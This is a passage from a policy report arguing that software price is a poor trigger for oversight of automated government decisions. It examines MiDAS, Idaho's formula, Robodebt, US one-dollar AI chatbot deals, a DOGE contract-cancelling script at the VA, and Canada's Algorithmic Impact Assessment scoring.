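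The decision doesn't include the cost of building the formula, which was probably small, since a state analyst could build it with statistical software from records the state already had. By 2016 the court had ordered the state to pay $400,234 for part of the plaintiffs' legal fees, which may well be more than the formula cost. But if $30,000 was a typical budget, the formula distributed over $100 million a year.

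### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in late 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* and FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) both put the system's cost at $47 million.

When a claim conflicted with other records, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Some conflicts arose because employers reported wages as quarterly totals, which don't show the weeks in which a person earned the money. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore look dishonest. Robodebt had the same weakness with yearly totals. MiDAS also often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing data.

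Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. According to the state's Auditor General, many people never received notice of the accusation. Only 8% of the findings that people appealed were upheld.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS's fraud findings, 93%, comes from an early review of some of the 53,633 cases flagged from late 2013 to mid-2015, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then finished reviewing 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 where the computer had started the case and then passed it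 to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

The agency does not explain which cases went to investigators, so their lower error rate may partly reflect a different mix of cases. But a 44% error rate is still terrible, so adding an employee at the end of the automated process did not make its accusations reliable.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. An earlier release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed only 5% of reversals to there having been no overpayment. The agency had an interest in this conclusion, but overpayment does differ from fraud, which requires intent. MiDAS may have been fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at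 finding fraud, because two conflicting numbers in a database are not evidence of the intent on which the penalty depended.

Michigan ran MiDAS without active human oversight for nearly two years, until about August 2015. The Auditor General published a critical audit in February 2016, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to review every case. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that people who sued won a further $20 million settlement after waiting almost nine years, and estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

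| | Robodebt | Idaho's formula | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Software unpublished; whole scheme A$971 million | Unpublished, probably small | $47 million |
| People | About 433,000 billed | About 3,600 in the programme | 49,910 in the fraud cases reviewed |
| Main error | Treated average income as actual income | Built on 733 of 3,512 records; too little for 10–15% of people | 85% of computer-only fraud findings reversed |
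| Harm | A$751 million recovered from people; deaths | Support cut by up to 42% | Penalties of up to four times the disputed sum |
| Review | Cabinet, auditors, Ombudsman | Case-by-case reconsideration, until the state abolished it | Auditor General, over two years after launch |
| How it ended | Legal challenges, 2019 | Injunction, then the 2016 ruling | Automatic findings ended about August 2015; refunds followed in 2017 |

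### Reviewing delivery and reviewing effects

Idaho's formula shows that a cheap system can do serious harm. It affected far fewer people than the systems in Australia and Michigan, but someone who loses 40% of their daily support may end up in an institution. A spending threshold like New South Wales's A$5 million would almost certainly have missed the formula.

These three cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often cheap systems are dangerous. Thousands of cheap government spreadsheets may never have hurt anyone. But the cases do show that a low price alone is not a sufficient reason to skip a review.

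A spending trigger based on the money a system hands out or takes back would probably have covered all three systems. Idaho's tool distributed perhaps $100 million a year, and Robodebt's package had a savings target of A$1.7 billion. Finance officials know such figures before a system starts, and the figures are about as hard to dispute as a project budget. This trigger would also cover some harmless payment software and miss systems that harm people in other ways, such as faulty facial recognition. For benefits and debts, though, this amount tracks potential harm much more closely than the software's price does.

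MiDAS and Robodebt present a different problem. A large budget does attract attention, but often to the wrong questions. A review of a project's delivery covers whether it will arrive on time, stay within budget and produce the promised savings. A project can pass that review and still fail a review of its effects, which covers whether its decisions are legal, how often they are wrong, what happens to people when they are, and how those people can get them corrected.

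The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the federal government's auditor, examined seven compliance measures in *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance budget measures*. One was a forerunner of Robodebt, according to Government News' *Human Services fraud and compliance blitz draws fire from Audit Office*. The audit's three main questions were whether the departments had sound processes for designing the measures, whether they monitored them, and whether the measures had achieved "expected savings and other benefits". The auditors judged only two of the seven effective and found that savings had missed their targets in four. But none of the main questions directly addressed whether the debts were lawful or correct.

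Savings are a misleading measure of such a scheme. If the farm worker in the example gives up and pays A$5,525 that she does not owe, the payment counts as a saving. In 2017, a Senate committee found that the department had a conflict of interest, because it collected more money if people struggled to prove their real income. A senior official later told another parliamentary committee that he was satisfied with the project because it had achieved considerable savings, and that the department had also measured effects on the community.

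The same department had a more ordinary project failure during this period. It spent A$102.3 million on replacing its child support computer system, but the new software was so incomplete that staff had to use it alongside the old one, which kept parents waiting. The government suspended the project in mid-2018. A delivery review can catch this kind of failure. The federal Digital Transformation Agency had the project in its investment data, but it had no part in developing Robodebt, whose design was finished before the agency's standard for digital services took effect. In January 2017, after complaints about Robodebt had started, the department asked the agency how to improve its screens.

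The trial of Robodebt's online system began in the month planned. MiDAS also worked much as the state intended. It cost far more than any plausible budget threshold, but a reviewer concerned with delivery might have seen nothing wrong with its automatic fraud findings. According to FOX 17, a report by the state's technology department described MiDAS as designed to operate efficiently and without human intervention.

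Financial checks can be improved rather than abolished. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point, and that departments document the assumptions behind projected savings so that the finance department can test them. It also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions for technical soundness and fairness, and did not tie that body's work to a project's cost. The two proposals complement each other because the budget requirements apply to expensive plans before they start, while the audit body could review a cheap formula like Idaho's.

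Even reviews of a system's effects can fail, as two did with Robodebt. Government lawyers correctly identified the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme existed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, but its most important recommendation was that letters should warn people about averaging, which left the averaging in place. Australia's anti-corruption watchdog has since found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the watchdog referred neither official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

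A risk questionnaire would not have solved this, because the same department would have filled it in. A reviewer needs to be able to test the system. For Robodebt, a reviewer could have taken a few hundred old cases in which staff had already obtained payslips, applied the averaging to them and counted the false debts. This might have taken two people a month, so it would easily have passed the review-value test set out earlier.

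### Simple software and modern AI

None of the three systems used modern machine learning. Robodebt divided a yearly income by the number of fortnights, and MiDAS compared records and issued findings automatically. Idaho used statistical software to derive its formula from past records, which made its system the closest to a trained model, but the formula was still a list of amounts to add and subtract.

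This somewhat strengthens the case against using price as a guide to harm. The systems were dangerous because governments let their output decide who got money. Like Revenue NSW's orders, all three might have fallen outside a rule that covered only AI. Simple software can also be very cheap, so there may be many more tools like Idaho's than a register of AI projects would show.

Newer systems may be harder to review than the ones in these cases. Anyone can redo Robodebt's calculation on paper, and Idaho's court could follow a budget line by line once the state had released the formula. If an agency used a language model to read case files and recommend budgets, a reviewer might have no formula to inspect. Testing the model on old cases would still work, but finding errors that affect only certain kinds of people would take more cases, and the agency would have to repeat the tests whenever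 the supplier changed the model.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether spending is a good trigger for oversight of frontier models, because training compute predicts what a model can do better than the price of MiDAS predicted the harm it could cause.

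## One-dollar AI contracts in the United States government

In August 2025, US federal agencies could give ChatGPT to their entire staff for $1, whereas Michigan's fraud software cost $47 million. Federal purchasing rules add scrutiny as the price rises, so a $1 order gets almost none. The same year, an engineer working at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrote an AI script that marked contracts for cancellation. Because he built it in-house, there was no AI purchase to review.

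### What buyers check at each price

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, has two main thresholds. On 1 October 2025, the micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

An official can make purchases of up to $15,000 without asking for competing quotes if the price seems reasonable, according to FAR's *Purchase guidelines* (2026). Between the two thresholds, the official must seek as much competition as is practicable, generally among small businesses, decide that the price is fair, and keep a record of the quotes. These steps come from *Simplified Procedures for Noncommercial Acquisitions*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains government buyers.

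The fuller procedures begin above $350,000, although certain commercial products qualify for simplified ones up to $9 million. Above $900,000, an official who wants to avoid open competition needs someone more senior to approve the reasons. Above $2.5 million, the supplier may have to hand over its cost data.

These tiers suit their purpose of protecting public money. An official can normally waste no more than $10,000 on a $10,000 purchase, so the price directly limits the loss. The FAR guidelines also allow for the fact that checking a price may cost more than it saves. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, agencies made about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less, many of them for office supplies. If an official spent one hour checking each award, at an assumed $100 an hour, the checks would cost about $56 million a year.

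An older text of the FAR, which the law firm Crowell reproduces, lists the purposes of simplified procedures as reducing administrative costs, helping small businesses win contracts, promoting efficiency and avoiding unnecessary burdens. It doesn't mention harm to the public. The tiers weren't designed to measure harm, so criticising them for measuring it badly is a little unfair.

When an agency buys something to respond to a major disaster, or to defend against a cyber, nuclear or biological attack, the simplified acquisition threshold rises to $1 million inside the United States and $2 million abroad. Scrutiny starts at a higher price even though the stakes are higher, because in an emergency a delay can do more harm than overpaying. That makes sense for generators, but software that decides which families get disaster aid would qualify for the same higher threshold.

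Agencies can also buy software and licences as micro-purchases if their own policies allow it. DAU's *Contracting Cone* warns that they may not split a purchase to stay below the threshold, and that other requirements, such as those on cybersecurity, still apply. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of federal procurement rules, requires no written contract clauses for a micro-purchase, and only one clause, on unauthorised financial obligations, applies automatically. Nearly all agencies have adopted the rewrite while formal rulemaking continues, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

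### Chatbots for a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government, arranged the cheap chatbot deals under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI offered the whole executive branch its product for large organisations for $1 per agency for a year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Anthropic and Google made similar offers later the same month (Token Runner, *A Dollar a Year*, 2026), and GSA's *OneGov IT* lists three more.

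| Tool | Introductory price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges from October 2026 until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | Extended to 31 October 2026, then 40% off usage charges |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | Listed until 14 March 2027 |
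| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Listed until 30 April 2027 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Free for the first year | End dates vary |

Accounts differ on whether the $1 price was per agency or per user. OpenAI announced a price per agency, but by May 2026 GSA listed ChatGPT at $1 per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, also describes Anthropic's price as $1 per user.

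Whether the price is $1 per user or $1 per agency hardly matters for oversight. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user a year for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency would cross the micro-purchase threshold with its 79th user and the simplified acquisition threshold with its 1,833rd. At $1 per user, it could give the tool to 15,000 people without crossing either threshold. At $1 per agency, it would never cross either. Staff can do the same things with the tool at all three prices.

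GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI tools, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That is roughly 28,000 people per order, though many of them may never have logged in. OpenAI counted just over 1 million users, including those in state and local governments.

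GSA says that OneGov orders are not exempt from the normal ordering rules. But those rules require very little for an order below $15,000 from one of GSA's pre-negotiated contracts. FAR's *Ordering procedures for supplies, and services not requiring a statement of work* lets an agency pick any contractor on the list that meets its needs. OneGov was partly meant to help agencies avoid a long purchase. GSA quoted Laura Stanton, who ran its purchasing arm, as saying that agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition".

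GSA did some checking on agencies' behalf by negotiating standard terms on support, security patches and access controls. An agency buying a few licences on a purchase card would get less. But those terms apply to the product, and GSA could not have known whether a caseworker would use the chatbot to tidy up an email or to recommend refusing someone a pension.

### When the introductory prices ended

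OpenAI's dollar deal ended on 30 September 2026. Its replacement has no minimum order, and OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies now pay by the token. Anthropic moved to token pricing too, while Google kept its $0.47 price in a second extension of its deal (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

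Paying by the token ties the price to use, but it makes spending only a slightly better indicator of how many people an AI system affects. If an agency's staff pasted 100,000 disability claims into a chatbot, each 20,000 tokens long, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, the bill would be $10,000, or $5,000 with a 50% discount. Either amount is below the micro-purchase limit. A few programmers who run AI agents all day could spend more than that without affecting any member of the public. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), Forrester analyst Tracy Woo makes the related point that a small group of "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

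The introductory prices also weakened the tiers as a protection for public money. A price limits waste only if it is the whole cost, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, argues that here it was not. Her paper on the deals, quoted by FedScoop, warns that the true costs, including dependence on the tools and weaker bargaining power, "arrive later". By the time an agency has to renew, its staff have built their work around the chatbot and do not want to switch. The renewals so far look milder than she warned, since the discounts are large and agencies can stop buying at any time, but the discounts are hard to value because nobody can predict the bill.

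A spending rule could handle such deals better if it counted what a tool would normally cost instead of what the agency pays. GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, a figure that Token Runner describes as unaudited and based on list prices. That averages almost $12 million for each of 120 orders, well above the $9 million ceiling for simplified purchases. The true average is lower if agencies have placed many more orders since May. Counting list prices would at least have brought the largest orders to a senior official's attention, but it would not have covered software that has no list price.

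### The Veterans Affairs script

Sahil Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, according to a ProPublica investigation excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. He quickly built a tool that used outdated, cheap AI models to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without.

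The script gave the model contracts along with written instructions. According to the part that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the model had to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, then decide whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. Anything not "directly supporting patient care" was munchable, but medical records systems and health-care IT that directly supported patients were not.

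The model applied these instructions badly. ProPublica reported that it marked a contract for internet service as munchable, although the VA needs the internet. It also made up the size of some contracts. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, who had the script and its results, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the prompt was long, confusing and full of ambiguities. A better prompt would have prevented some of the mistakes, but deciding what a hospital can do without takes knowledge of hospitals, which ProPublica concluded that both Lavingia and the model lacked.

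Lavingia admitted there had been mistakes, but said the department cancelled no contract "without human review". He put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees, who decided what to do. Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. The department said it would avoid cutting contracts that directly affected care, according to ProPublica's report, republished by Truthout. The department had not explained how it would bring the contractors' work in-house, as envisaged in the script's instructions, while also cutting its own staff.

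The department cancelled hundreds of contracts, but it is unclear how many the script accounted for. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that because of the department's "stonewalling," there was no reason to be confident that anyone had checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful.

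Human review may have caught the internet contract. But Michigan's investigators let many wrong fraud findings through, so Lavingia's assurance means little without evidence of what the VA employees checked.

The department had no contract for the script, so no purchasing threshold, however low, could have covered it. A trigger based on the money a system controls would have worked for the benefit systems, and it fits this case better because the script helped decide what happened to contracts worth far more than the script itself. But even that trigger works only if someone outside the team knows the script exists.

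### The rule for high-impact AI

The federal government already had a rule that did not depend on price. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued two memoranda. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, so it offers little guidance on a script that an employee writes. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, however they obtained it.

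M-25-21 places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety", under the definition quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. This single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for rights and safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

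Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system for harm, train the staff who use it, and have a fail-safe to limit any damage. People must be able to appeal, and users must be able to give feedback. These practices would have addressed several of the failures in Idaho and Michigan. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

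An agency can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 of them what they had done, and the results were mixed:

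- The VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review.
- The State Department's inventory gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.
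- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the duties.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no updated inventories.

Homeland Security's silence was the most worrying because its agents use a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and look up their identities. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had had two years to prepare since the Biden administration introduced similar practices in March 2024.

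Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that was not even classed as high-impact. The low number may not be a good sign, because an agency has little need for a waiver if it can reclassify the tool instead. Reclassification may leave only a changed spreadsheet entry, without the public explanation that comes with a waiver.

Some reclassifications were probably correct. For example, the Department of Energy changed the rating of two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant is harmless as most people use it. But M-25-21 defines high impact by what a decision is based on, and people can use a chatbot for thousands of different decisions. If one employee starts using it to rank disability claims, the agency has a new high-impact use. Because this change requires no purchase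 or software installation, nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the rating.

The words "principal basis" give agencies another way to avoid the high-impact classification. The VA script only produced a list, and Lavingia said that people made the decisions. The department could have argued on those grounds that the script was not high-impact, and M-25-21 leaves that judgment to the agency itself. A stricter definition would cover any output that changes which cases a person looks at first, which would have included the script.

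### When price is the only gate

Federal agencies therefore have two checks, one for purchases and one for high-impact uses. The second works only if the agency recognises a use as high-impact. GSA, which arranged the one-dollar deals, published an AI inventory that did not sort its uses by risk. If nobody has asked about a tool's risk, the purchasing check is the only one it goes through, and officials may take a valid order as a sign that someone approved the tool for the job, when it shows only that the price was acceptable.

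Lowering the purchasing thresholds would not help. Even a threshold of zero would miss the VA script, and it would send more than half a million small purchases a year to reviewers. A better approach would be to keep the price tiers for overseeing spending and attach the question about harm to something every tool needs.

Access to records may be a good trigger for oversight. Before anyone connects an AI tool to benefit claims, medical files or contracts, the office in charge of those records could ask what decisions the output will influence and who can reverse them. Canada's government asks similar questions before a department automates a decision, regardless of the software's price. A $1 chatbot, a free trial and a homemade script would all face the same check, which harmless tools would pass in a few minutes.

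Some uses would still escape oversight. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An employee who already has access to a claim can copy it into a chatbot on a personal phone without a purchase order or new permission. An agency can find such use only by checking the decisions themselves, for instance by sampling refused claims and asking staff how they reached those decisions.

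## Canada's impact score for automated decisions

Before a Canadian federal department can use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a visa, it has to fill in a questionnaire. The questions would be the same for a $1 chatbot and a $47 million fraud system. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets.

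The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, is required by the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains both. It last updated its guidance on the questionnaire in May 2026.

### Which systems need a score

The directive applies whenever a system makes or supports a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, giving an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary is enough. A Canadian agency could not avoid the directive by arguing that a system's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision, though an American agency can use that argument to claim that a tool is not high-impact.

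Whether a system needs an assessment depends on how it is used. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers needs one, but a chatbot that summarises news articles for staff does not. The requirement also covers systems that are not AI, so Idaho's spreadsheet and Michigan's fraud software would both have needed an assessment.

The guide exempts systems that only "automate calculations" or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt shows the danger of this exemption. Its averaging was a simple division, so an official could have wrongly called it a calculation, even though the law did not prescribe averaging and the guide lists data matching among the activities it covers. The department itself decides whether the exemption applies, with advice from its own lawyers.

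The directive also leaves out some systems regardless of their risk. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute. If that agency ran a system like Revenue NSW's bank orders, the system would need no score. The directive also excludes national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly. Revenue NSW's orders, Robodebt, MiDAS and Idaho's formula all date from before then.

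### How the points add up

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the arithmetic. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The points come from six areas: the project (up to 22), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the decision (8), the impact (52) and the data (55). The total is the raw impact score, and its percentage of 169 gives the level:

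| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

Cost plays little part in Canada's impact score. None of the questions listed in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) concerns the project's budget or the value of a contract. A department can tick "Lower transaction costs of an existing program" as a reason for automating, or "Service costs are too high" as the consequence of not going ahead, but both answers are about the service, not the price of the software.

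More surprisingly, no question concerns the number of people affected. The department gives only the proportion of its clients the system will be used on. A system used on all 500 applicants for a rare permit is therefore in the top band, while one used on a fifth of two million benefit claimants is in the bottom band, even though its expected harm could be far greater.

The weights are also odd for a score meant to measure impact. The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions. A system with the worst answer to every impact question, and no points from anything else, would score 31% and fall in Level II. A real system would get some points elsewhere, but it would need about 34 such points to reach Level III.

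The type of decision matters even less. It has eight categories, including licensing, social assistance and law enforcement, and a maximum of eight points, which suggests that each category is worth one point. Helping to investigate crimes would then add no more to the score than helping to issue fishing licences. The EU's AI Act names certain uses as high-risk, but in Canada no single answer can put a system in a high level. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, a list of unacceptable uses that would apply regardless of points, such as policing action based only on a predicted crime score.

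Safeguards can lower the score, but only by a fixed percentage. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails, appeals and privacy. A department can deduct 15% from its raw score if it gets at least 62 of these points (80%), and otherwise deducts nothing.

A system with a raw score of 48, or 28%, is at Level II. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but with 62 its score falls to 48 × 0.85 = 40.8, or 24%, which is Level I. One extra safeguard can therefore remove the duty to get an outside review. Limiting the reduction to 15% is still a good idea, because even perfect safeguards cannot bring a raw score of 60% down to Level I. NSW's 2022 framework had no similar limit.

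The tool's worst rule covers missing information. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. A team that has investigated its system's risks can therefore get a higher impact score than a team that has not. Telling departments to choose the option with the highest score would be just as simple and would give them a reason to find out the answer.

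### What each level requires

The duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* rise with the level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as III |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
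| Peer review, published before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept, test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

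In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed to strengthen the requirements for the lower impact levels. Level I systems would need a public notice, training for staff and approval from an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme. The current guidance mentions approval of each assessment, which was one of the proposals. It numbers some clauses differently from the draft, so the Secretariat seems to have changed other details before adopting the new text.

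The biggest step is from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of what can go wrong without human judgment. But as in Michigan, a human decision is not much of a safeguard unless the official has the time and information to disagree with the software. The step from Level I to Level II may matter more, because Level II is the first to involve someone from outside the project.

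### One assessment, step by step

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these cases have come in each year since 2013, with more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and staff can work on the others.

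The assessment gives no cost and lists the project's IT plan number as "N.A." A unit within the Employment Insurance programme developed the model itself, so oversight based on spending might well have missed it.

The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, apparently the one in an older edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points:

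| Area | Points scored | Maximum then | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 126 | 169 |

The department got the two project points for answering that service would be slow without the model, and the one decision point because the decision involves social assistance. Two of the nine impact points are for partial automation. The other seven come from seven scales, including reversibility, duration, and effects on rights, health and economic interests. The department chose the mildest answer on each scale, which is worth one point.

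Most of the score comes from the data. The model uses personal information (4 points) in decisions about the same people (2), combines several sources (4) and connects to other IT systems (4). Four other answers, such as who collected the data, add one point each.

The raw score is 30 ÷ 126 = 23.8%, which is Level I. The department got 29 of 46 mitigation points, or 63%, so it received no deduction.

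With three more points, the model would have scored 33, or 26.2%, and been in Level II. (Thirty-two points would have been 25.4%, which falls between the published ranges.) A different answer to one or two questions could have added those three points.

The department answered that its algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The first answer is hard to reconcile with the department's other answer that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. The two questions in the algorithm area were worth six points together. If each was worth three, answering "Yes" to the question about whether the algorithm would be difficult to interpret or explain would have moved the model to Level II.

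The impact scales could have done the same. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and expected it to be brief. But it also wrote that the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change and, in the worst case, would miss someone entitled to a higher benefit. The model deals with claims that have ended or gone dormant, so an underpayment could last until the person asked about it. If each step on a scale adds one point, rating economic interests as "high" and duration as "months" would have added three points.

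At Level II, an outside expert would have reviewed the model and could have asked what happens to the other 10%. The department would also have had to tell the public that it was using the model, which Level I does not require. One of the department's main safeguards is that officers will recalculate a claim if the person inquires, but someone who does not know that software closed their case has little reason to inquire. The department also planned random manual checks of the cases with no expected change, a better safeguard because it does not depend on the claimant.

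The model was rated Level II with a raw score of 33. Another eight mitigation points would have qualified it for the 15% deduction and brought it back to Level I.

### Forecasts by the people who want the system

World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools in Dubai and Ghana. The people who fill in the questionnaire usually want the system, and a high score means more work and delay for them, which gives them a reason to score it low. Officials and legislators in New South Wales argued over the same weakness.

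In the Employment Insurance assessment, for example, the department answered six different questions with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog and letting officers focus on critical tasks. Three of those answers were supposed to explain why the harm would be small or brief, but they gave only the department's reasons for wanting the model. The department also answered that the model connects to other IT systems, and later claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections. These problems suggest that nobody checked the form carefully, though they don't show that the model was dangerous.

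Publication is the best reply to this objection. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the tool's design, argued that published answers to standard questions would let researchers and civil society compare systems. Anyone can find the contradictions above because the department had to publish its answers. However, a department completes the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, and has to publish only the second version. By then it has already built the system, and critics have little time to change anything.

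Fixed questions help too, but the answers that are hardest to fudge are the ones least connected to harm. A department can hardly deny that it uses personal information, because anyone familiar with the system would know, but it can describe almost any effect on people as "little to no impact".

Peer review would catch more, but it is required only from Level II up, and the department's own answers determine the level. A department that understates the risk can therefore land at Level I and avoid the review that would have exposed the mistake. The department also chooses the expert, who may be a contractor it pays. Under the 2024 proposals, experts would at least examine the assessment as well as the system.

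The Secretariat can ask for documents that support an answer in an assessment, and the 2023 directive preserves the government's right to test proprietary software for an audit or investigation. But the directive does not provide for routine rescoring. If auditors rescored a random tenth of the Level I assessments each year and published the results, departments would have more reason to answer carefully. This would cost little because there are so few assessments.

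### Whether departments comply

Measuring how well departments comply would require counting the systems that needed an assessment as well as the published assessments. Counting only the published assessments would miss any system that a department never assessed.

The Secretariat does not seem to have been confident that departments were complying, since the first goal of its fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The 2023 directive required departments to publish assessments, but not to confirm to the Secretariat that they had followed the rules. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive, and that the department submit it before launch. The current guidance mentions a second reporting duty that was not in the 2023 text, so some version of this proposal is probably now in force.

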